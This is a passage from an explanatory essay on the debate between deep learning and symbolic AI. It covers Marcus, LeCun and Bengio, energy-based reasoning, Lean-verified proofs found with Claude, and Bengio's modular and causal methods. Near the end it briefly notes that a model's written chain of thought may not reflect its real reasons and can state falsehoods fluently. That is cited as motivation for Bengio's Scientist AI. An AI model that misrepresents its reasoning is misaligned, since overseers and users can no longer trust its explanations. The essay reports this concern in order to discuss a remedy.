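Marcus answered the June essay that August in *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*. He first objects to how the essay defines a hybrid. He argues that a network that learns to manipulate symbols is still a hybrid, because how a system arises is a separate question from how it works. This dispute is about terminology, since Browning and LeCun can accept the word "hybrid" and still deny that anyone has to build the symbolic part.

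Marcus also calls their view "a monumental concession, if not a complete about-face". He points to the 2015 call to replace rule-based manipulation of symbols, and to LeCun's dismissal of Marcus's 2018 defence of symbols as "mostly wrong". He quotes the Stanford computer scientist Christopher Manning, who sensed "some evolution" in LeCun's position. LeCun's tone had certainly changed, but the change was visible a year earlier in the Turing lecture with Bengio and Hinton. It is also smaller than Marcus suggests, because the concession covers only what a system can do.

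Marcus has the stronger case on the facts. Browning and LeCun attribute to him the view that a system without symbol manipulation at the start will never have it. But in his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, he called learning it unlikely, not impossible, because simple three-layer networks failed to learn several aspects of it and because infants generalise abstract patterns to new examples. In his laboratory's best-known experiment, seven-month-olds heard syllables in a pattern such as "ga ti ga" and then distinguished new syllables in that pattern from new syllables in a different one. Browning and LeCun discuss neither reason. Neither is decisive, since small networks are a poor guide to large ones and a seven-month-old has already heard a great deal of speech. The infant results do count against the view that people acquire symbols only through maps, rituals and a long adolescence.

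Marcus's best question is why LeCun rejects built-in symbol manipulation when he accepts so much other built-in structure. Convolutional networks, LeCun's most famous work, have a built-in constraint that makes them learn far more efficiently. In 2022 LeCun also proposed an architecture for an intelligent agent with six modules. They perceive the state of the world, predict what an action would do to it, compute the cost of the result, propose actions, hold short-term memories, and configure the other modules for the task. Part of the cost module is "hard-wired" and never learns. It computes the agent's discomfort, which is similar to pain in an animal.

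He thinks Browning and LeCun never give a reason, but the June essay contains one. Convolution is differentiable. So is the cost module, which is fixed but still smooth, so the other modules can learn from its derivatives. LeCun objects to discreteness rather than innateness. According to Scientific American, he has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. This is an engineering objection, and training by reward weakens it. It also means that the June essay's contrast between building in and learning doesn't describe what LeCun accepts and rejects.

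### What LeCun keeps from classical AI

The agent in LeCun's architecture plans by searching, as symbolic programs did. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation with James Manyika of Google, LeCun credits classical AI with the basic scheme of intelligent inference, in which one component checks whether a proposed solution is good and another looks for the best one. He calls this "absolutely crucial".

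LeCun's example of how it went wrong is the General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed in the late 1950s. The program compared the current situation with the goal, picked an operation that would reduce the difference, and set a subgoal if that operation wasn't yet possible. LeCun says its creators did not realise that search is intractable most of the time. A travelling salesman who must visit *n* cities and return home has (*n*−1)!/2 possible routes, which is 181,440 for ten cities and about 6 × 10¹⁶ for twenty.

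This is harsh on Newell and Simon. They knew that exhaustive search was hopeless, so their program worked on differences instead of trying everything. They didn't have the theory of intractable problems, which mostly dates from the 1970s. They also had no way for the program to learn what was worth trying, so people had to specify which operations reduced which differences. LeCun's example of the remedy is a game-playing program that uses a neural network to score every possible move and explores only the best. He says the idea goes back to the 1960s and that the training methods are what matter.

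LeCun also wants AI systems to search in "an abstract continuous representation space" rather than among written answers. He believes people search this way. He says a pure language model doesn't search at all, because it produces one token (a word or part of a word) after another. He calls writing many answers and picking the best a "very primitive" form of search.

In LeCun's architecture, a world model *f* predicts the next state from the present state and an action, *s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), and the agent looks for the actions with the lowest total cost *C*. If the model and the cost are smooth, the agent can compute ∂*C*/∂*a* and adjust each action slightly to lower the cost. For example, a robot whose hand would end up ten centimetres left of a cup can work out from the error which way to move. Words can't be adjusted gradually like this because there are no half-way points between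 them.

Continuity helps with the cup, but it doesn't make intractable problems tractable. A search that always moves downhill can get stuck in a dip that isn't the lowest, and rewriting the traveling salesman problem with continuous numbers leaves it just as hard. In mathematics, it is also unclear what being slightly closer to a correct proof would mean, since one false step makes a proof invalid.

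LeCun has since taken a role at Logical Intelligence, a company that works on exact reasoning. It lists him as founding chair of its Technical Research Board. In the company's announcement, which SpaceDaily carried, he said that "true reasoning should be formulated as an optimization problem". The company's *Energy-Based Models for Reasoning* describes a model called Kona that gives a chain of reasoning an energy, which is low when the chain respects the constraints and high when it breaks them. Kona can score an unfinished chain and locate the faulty step.

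For a Sudoku grid, the energy could be the number of repeated digits in rows, columns and boxes, so that a solved grid has energy zero. A programmer could write that function, which would put the rules of Sudoku into the system by hand however it searches, or the system could learn the function from examples. Calling a reasoner "energy-based" therefore doesn't settle whether it is symbolic. The company that LeCun advises also reports that another of its systems, Aleph, solves PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems written for proof checkers. Proof checkers are hand-built symbolic tools, so the company depends on such tools for at least part of its work, though LeCun, as an adviser, may not have designed any of it.

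### Code, proofs and who did what

By 2025 language models were calling such tools routinely. In July of that year, Marcus argued in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* that this made them hybrids. When OpenAI's o3 model writes and runs a Python program, the interpreter is a symbolic system that people wrote and built in. He cited tests with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of rings between three pegs. Models failed with eight rings when researchers at Apple made them solve it without code, but they did much better when another group let them write code.

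Marcus is right that the combined system is a hybrid, but the network writes the general rule and the interpreter only executes it. Eight rings take 2⁸ − 1 = 255 moves. The program that generates them is a few lines long: to move *n* rings, move *n* − 1 out of the way, move the largest, and move the *n* − 1 back on top. The interpreter runs those lines and makes all 255 moves without error. Marcus had said that networks have trouble learning general rules with variables, but here the network wrote such a rule and made mistakes when it tried to carry out the moves itself.

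He replies that models write good code when the problem resembles their training examples. The Hanoi program is in many textbooks.

No textbook contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released one in November 2026. He had found it with the company's model Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, which Williams thinks is probably more than all the Lean code that people have ever written (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). In September OpenAI had announced a solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, which was also fully in Lean (Computational Complexity, *Navier-Stokes and Lean*, 2026).

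The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the proof because experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people compiled the code without errors, two independent tools confirmed that the code proves that exact statement, and several proof checkers accepted every step. Andrew Sutherland of MIT recorded in his *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules passed and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

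This checking is symbolic AI's method at its best. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that every Lean proof has to pass through a small trusted program called the kernel. The kernel follows rules that people designed, not rules it learned. Breitner's own checker comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) gives much of the credit to Lean, which he calls a "special-purpose symbolic AI solving system", and to Mathlib, a library of over two million lines of mathematics that people had formalised over years. He also credits Alpöge, who guided the work for months, and doubts that current AI could have done it alone.

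"Solving system" overstates Lean's part, because Claude and Alpöge had to find the proof that Lean made reliable. Lean can fill in routine steps, and Mathlib supplied definitions and known theorems, but the kernel only accepts or rejects. Checking still makes a large difference in a long proof. Suppose a model gets each line right 999 times in 1,000, independently of the others. A proof of 1,000 lines would then be flawless 37% of the time, and one of 17 million lines practically never (the probability is about 10⁻⁷³⁸⁷). If a checker catches each bad line at once and the model tries again, the model needs on average only 1.001 attempts per line. But if the model's chance of a correct line were one in 10²⁰, the checker would reject almost every line. Real lines are not independent, and a checker can establish that a lemma is true but not that it helps prove the theorem.

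This is strong evidence for the main claim of the June essay. A system that couldn't keep track of variables, or combine definitions in the right order, would not write 17 million lines that compile, however strict the checker. Nobody programmed that ability into Claude. It learned it largely from mathematics and code that people had written, which is close to how Browning and LeCun think people learn symbols, from a culture that already has them. In 2022 Marcus had placed deep learning among systems that don't reliably acquire symbol manipulation, citing Minerva, a model that struggled to multiply four-digit numbers. He can still attribute the reliability to Lean, but he can no longer say that the networks lack the ability. A finished proof doesn't show what happens inside the networks while they use it.

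The essay's argument against built-in symbolic modules holds up less well. Lean is as discrete as any module could be, and it has clearly not held the networks back. The bottleneck objection doesn't apply to Lean because it checks reasoning that happens elsewhere. Marcus adds that formal checking is straightforward in mathematics but rarely available in medicine or business, where a network would have to be right without it.

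Mathematics is a lenient test for the August essay, since Browning and LeCun say language is good at relations between abstract objects. Claude also learns from images and rewards, so it isn't the text-only system they had in mind. LeCun still holds their view of the physical world. In October 2026 he and Randall Balestriero published a paper on a small model. Cadot (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* that, according to the paper, this model forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size.

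The proofs are harder to reconcile with what LeCun told Manyika about search. Claude wrote its proof as tokens, and the checker evaluated it as tokens. A language model computes with continuous vectors between tokens, so LeCun could credit some of the work to his side's approach. But he had called producing token sequences and rating them very primitive, and with an exact checker doing the rating, that method has solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than a century.

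## Does Bengio's System 2 deep learning bring symbolic AI back?

Bengio thinks symbolic AI was right to aim for deliberate reasoning, and since about 2017 he has tried to get neural networks to do it. He says this isn't a return to symbols, but Marcus disagrees, and the two debated the question in December 2019.

### What classical AI lacked

In his Turing Award lecture in Heidelberg in September 2019, Bengio attributed classical AI's failure partly to its reliance on people to supply the knowledge, from which the machine only drew inferences. But much of what people know, including much of common sense, is intuitive, and they can't communicate it. He said the systems also learned little, handled uncertainty badly and had no grounding in perception and action.

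The point about intuition is stronger than the usual complaint about the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, which is that expert knowledge is expensive to collect. Paying for more interviews can overcome that problem, but interviews can't extract what an expert is unable to put into words. The point about intuition doesn't explain every failure, since what MYCIN lacked about cholera was easy to put into words. MYCIN did handle uncertainty, but only by a rule of thumb. In the 1980s, Judea Pearl and others replaced such rules with probability theory over graphs of named variables, and Bengio borrows heavily from that work.

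In the same lecture he described System 2 as what symbolic AI "was trying to do". *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (Goyal and Bengio, 2020) illustrates the two systems with a drive home from the office. On the usual route the driver can chat with a passenger, because System 1 handles the driving quickly and without conscious effort. At a road block the driver has to stop talking and think. System 2 takes seconds, while System 1 can take a tenth of a second, but System 2 can handle situations the driver has never practised. It also depends on System 1 for the ideas it considers. Bengio wanted to connect the two in a system that was "all neural".

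### The keynote

Bengio (2019) compared his programme with symbolic AI on one slide of his December keynote at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning*. He argued that to avoid symbolic AI's pitfalls, a system must learn efficiently on a large scale, ground its concepts in System 1, use distributed representations and handle uncertainty. It must also search efficiently, which for Bengio means that a network learns which possibilities are worth considering.

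Below these he listed what he still wanted, and the 2021 Turing lecture ends with much the same list. One item is systematic generalisation, and his example is escaping from a car by breaking the window with a headrest. Someone who has never seen or heard of this can think of it by combining what they know about headrests and glass. The combination may have zero probability in the training data, so even an infinite amount of such data would never include it.

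Bengio also wanted systems to represent knowledge in small, exchangeable pieces and to manipulate variables, instances and references. Goyal and Bengio contrast "if John is hungry then he looks for food" with the general rule that any X who is human and hungry looks for food, which also applies to people the system has not encountered.

MYCIN's programmers already had exchangeable pieces and variables, so a listener at the keynote understandably called Bengio's proposal a hybrid. According to TechTalks' *System 2 deep learning* (2019), Bengio rejected the label, and when he used the word "rule" he quickly added that he didn't mean it in the symbolic sense. Whether he was right depends on how his mechanisms work.

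### Attention and names

In an ordinary network, a unit always takes its input from the same units. Attention, which Bengio's group introduced for translation in 2014, selects the input according to its content. Each item has a key, which works like a name or a type, and a value, which holds the information. The part of the network receiving the input produces a query, and each key gets a score for how well it matches the query. The network then mixes the values, weighting each in proportion to *e* raised to its key's score. If the key for a ball scores 4 and the key for a hand scores 0, the ball's value gets a weight of *e*⁴/(*e*⁴ + 1), about 0.982, and the hand's gets 0.018.

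The receiving part now has a value, such as a position, but nothing that identifies the object it belongs to. Bengio proposes sending the key with the value. The receiver can later use the key to get the ball's speed as well. Programmers call this indirection, and Hinton's reduced descriptions served a similar purpose in 1988. Goyal and Bengio write that attention "implements variable binding", since a computation can accept any object whose key fits, just as a function in a program accepts any argument of the right type.

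### The consciousness prior

In *The Consciousness Prior*, Bengio (2017) proposed limiting how much a network attends to at once. By "consciousness" he means only awareness that a person can report, and by "prior" he means an inductive bias. The network keeps a very large unconscious state, and attention selects a few elements from it to form a tiny conscious state, which holds roughly as much as a sentence. Bengio assumes that these few elements are enough to make a useful statement about the world.

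In the keynote he put this in terms of a sparse factor graph. Let *V* be all the high-level variables, the ones people have words for. Then

P(*V*) ∝ ∏ₖ *f*ₖ(*V*⁽ᵏ⁾)

where each factor *f*ₖ scores how well the values of a small group of variables, *V*⁽ᵏ⁾, fit together. Bengio's example is "if I drop the ball, it will fall on the ground". One factor can cover whether the hand is holding the ball, whether it lets go, and where the ball is afterwards. The factor is high if the ball ends up on the ground and low if it stays in the air. The colour of the ball doesn't come into it.

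The formula restricts a distribution only if its factors are sparse, meaning that each contains few variables, because a single factor containing every variable can represent any distribution. With 20 yes-or-no variables, an unrestricted table needs 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 numbers, while twenty factors of three variables each need only 20 × 8 = 160. Goyal and Bengio point out that pixels don't have this property, since knowing three pixels rarely helps much in predicting a fourth. A network trained to find variables that do have it should therefore find something like the concepts behind words.

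RULE036 also relates a few named variables. Bengio noted that classical facts and rules fit a conscious state well, but said he was "not implying that we should return to the symbolic forms", because the underlying vectors would stay richer than any sentence.

The ball example has a weakness that McCarthy would have recognised. The sentence is short partly because the speaker leaves out conditions, such as that the ball isn't on a string and nobody catches it. A factor handles exceptions better than a strict rule because it gives only a probability. But to predict which balls won't fall, the system needs other factors for strings and catchers, and it has to detect when they are relevant.

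### Cause and effect

A system built from separate pieces should need to change only a few of them when the world changes. Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, turned this idea into a way of discovering causes. For example, rain makes people open umbrellas, but data from one climate can't establish that direction, because a model that treats umbrellas as the cause of rain can fit the data equally well.

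Suppose it rains half the time, and people have umbrellas open 80% of the time in rain and 10% of the time otherwise. In a dry season, the chance of rain falls to 10%, but people respond to rain as before. A model that starts with rain and predicts umbrellas has to change only the chance of rain. A model that starts with umbrellas and predicts rain has to change all three of its numbers. The chance of an open umbrella falls from 45% to 17%, the chance of rain given an open umbrella from 89% to 47%, and the chance of rain given no open umbrella from 18% to 2%.

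The gap widens when the variables have more possible values. Suppose *A* causes *B* and each has ten possible values. The correct model stores P(*A*), which takes 9 free numbers (the tenth follows because probabilities add up to 1), and P(*B*|*A*), which takes 10 × 9 = 90. If only P(*A*) changes, the correct model has to change only 9 numbers. The wrong model stores P(*B*) and P(*A*|*B*), and by Bayes' rule both depend on P(*A*), so all 99 numbers have to change. Relearning fewer numbers takes fewer examples. In 10,000 simulated runs, Bengio and colleagues found that the correct model typically adapted faster, with the largest difference in the first 10 to 20 examples. The advantage is much smaller if P(*B*|*A*) changes instead, because the correct model then has to relearn 90 numbers.

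The learner starts with a belief between 0 and 1 that *A* causes *B*, and training shifts that belief smoothly towards whichever causal model adapts better. A causal arrow is a classical form of explicit structure, but no person specifies it here, and the whole method is differentiable. The demonstration was small and used synthetic data. In the main experiment, the learner was given the two variables, and finding them in raw images is much harder.

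### Modules that compete

Goyal, Lamb and colleagues (2019), in *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, built the idea of separate pieces into a network. They replaced the single memory of an LSTM, then a standard network for sequences, with several small modules that each have their own memory and connection strengths. At each time step, every module compares its query with the input and with a blank. The modules whose queries match the input most strongly relative to the blank update their memories, and the others stay unchanged. The updated modules can then read from all the modules through attention. The designers choose the number of modules, but training determines what each one does.

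In one test, Goyal and colleagues trained networks to remember a short string of characters through a gap of 50 steps, then tested them with a gap of 200. The modular network's cross-entropy error was still 0.00, while a transformer's was 0.54 and the better of two LSTMs scored 3.56. In another test, networks learned to classify handwritten digits by reading images of 14 by 14 pixels one pixel at a time, then had to classify larger images.

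| Network | 16 × 16 | 19 × 19 | 24 × 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six modules, four active | 90.0% | 73.4% | 38.1% |
| Six modules, five active | 88.3% | 43.1% | 22.1% |
| LSTM (600 units) | 84.5% | 52.2% | 21.9% |
| Transformer | 91.2% | 51.6% | 22.9% |

The best version clearly beat the LSTM on the larger images, but with one more active module it did worse than the LSTM at 19 × 19, so modularity helped only with the right setting. Even the best version got most of the largest images wrong.

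After training on four bouncing balls, the modular network also predicted the paths of six to eight balls better than an LSTM did. This is closer to systematic generalisation, because the balls mostly move independently and a module that has learned how one ball moves can be applied to another.

For the Atari comparison, which Bengio showed in the keynote, Goyal and colleagues replaced the LSTM in an agent that learned video games with the modules. They left all other settings unchanged, ran three trials per game across the whole suite, and report a large improvement overall. This is weak evidence about systematic generalisation, because the agents weren't tested on new combinations after training. When the researchers removed the competition for input, scores dropped a lot but still beat the LSTM's, so competition accounts for only part of the gain. They say they weren't trying to beat highly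 tuned rival systems.

### The debate with Marcus

Bengio and Marcus debated at Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal, on 23 December 2019. *Thoughts on AI Debate 2* (2020), by a viewer, Gigasquid, reports that Bengio argued deep learning could reach general AI within its own paradigm, while Marcus argued it needed symbols and ideas from other disciplines. AIhub's *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI* (2020) reports that they agreed on combining deep learning with other methods but disagreed about terminology and history.

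Marcus later wrote in Noema that Bengio had "explicitly denied the need for symbol manipulation" that evening. To Marcus, the System 2 programme looks like an attempt to get what symbols were meant to provide, under another name. He also told MIT Technology Review that Bengio had said deep learning's only commitment was to being neurologically based. If Marcus remembers this correctly, much of their dispute is about terminology, because a symbol system made of artificial neurons would count as deep learning for Bengio and as symbol manipulation for Marcus. This is the same dilemma that Fodor and Pylyshyn raised.

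They do differ over how exact the operations have to be. In a symbolic program, X is either bound to the ball or it isn't. In the attention example above, X is 98.2% ball and 1.8% hand. If a network passed the value on 50 times with that weight and without correction, only about 40% of the ball would be left (0.982⁵⁰). Training can fix this by widening the gap between the scores. With a gap of 20, the hand's share falls to about two parts in a billion, and the binding is exact for practical purposes. But then a small change in the connection strengths hardly affects the attention weights, so the network gets almost no signal for correcting a wrong binding. This is a milder form of LeCun's objection to built-in symbol manipulation, because making an operation more exact makes it harder to learn through.

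After the debate, Bengio moved towards discrete representations. In *From Conscious Processing to System 2 Deep Learning*, a lecture in San Diego, Bengio (2021) stated on a slide headed "Discrete, symbolic, abstract concepts" that thoughts manipulate discrete entities, a claim Hinton would be unlikely to accept. Bengio also reported that restricting the messages inside a transformer to a limited set of codes raised its accuracy from 76% to 88% on one type of question about relations between shapes.

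The same lecture describes Neural Production Systems. "Production" is the traditional name for a rule like MYCIN's, and the design is close to the traditional one. A working memory holds several variables, the system picks the rule and the variables that best fit each other, and the rule changes one of them. But each rule is a small neural network that starts untrained. When the researchers trained the system on arithmetic, separate rules learned to perform addition, subtraction and multiplication.

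Marcus is therefore right about the form, since a symbolic programmer would also have built variables, rules and a mechanism for matching them. Goyal and Bengio themselves compare the matching to Prolog, a logic programming language. Bengio is right that nobody writes the rules, and that the variables hold vectors instead of bare tokens. He has consistently avoided hand-written knowledge, but not symbol manipulation, which he denied needing.

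### Reasoning without the modules

Goyal and Bengio predicted that bigger datasets and more computing power would be "important but insufficient" without further inductive biases. In *Deep Learning for System 2 Processing* (2020), Bengio supported this with the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that no learner can generalise without some assumptions. But the theorem doesn't favour any particular assumptions, and a transformer already has some built in.

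Today's reasoning models are large language models that, as far as their developers have disclosed, contain none of Bengio's competing modules or causal graphs. Such a model writes out its working at length before it answers. Every token it writes becomes part of its input, so the text serves as a memory. To multiply 23 by 17, it can write that 23 × 10 is 230 and 23 × 7 is 161, then add them to get 391. Developers train it by rewarding correct answers to problems whose answers can be checked, so nobody has to specify the steps.

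In November 2024 Bengio wrote in the Financial Times that OpenAI's o1, the first well-known model of this kind, had a form of the internal deliberation he associates with System 2. He thought AI might be close to human-level reasoning.

The chains of thought do have much of what Bengio had wanted to build in. They are sequential, they consist of discrete words, and each step usually involves only a few concepts, probably because the models learned from text, which people write one short statement at a time. Goyal and Bengio partly anticipated this when they described inductive biases as "training data in disguise" and accepted that more data can make up for weaker ones. After the mathematical proofs of 2026, it is hard to maintain that scale and training by reward were insufficient for difficult reasoning. Their case is stronger on learning from few examples, since these models still train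 on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Attention, the part of Bengio's programme that the field adopted, also lets a model refer back to its earlier reasoning steps.

But a written chain need not give the real reasons for an answer, and a model can write a false statement as fluently as a true one. Bengio's current proposal, Scientist AI, addresses these problems. He and his colleagues published it in February 2025, and that June he launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it. He wants a system that explains and predicts but, for safety, has no goals of its own. At a panel discussion summarised in Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence*, he presented it as a route to honest and reliable AI.

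The design has a world model that generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine that uses the theories to answer questions. Both keep track of uncertainty. The theories and questions can be explicit statements, and the system estimates how probable one statement is given others. Someone could ask it the question RULE036 addresses, which is how probable *Bacteroides* is given the laboratory findings. Scientist AI would have to learn its figure, and the theory behind it, from data, whereas MYCIN's 0.6 came from a physician's judgement.
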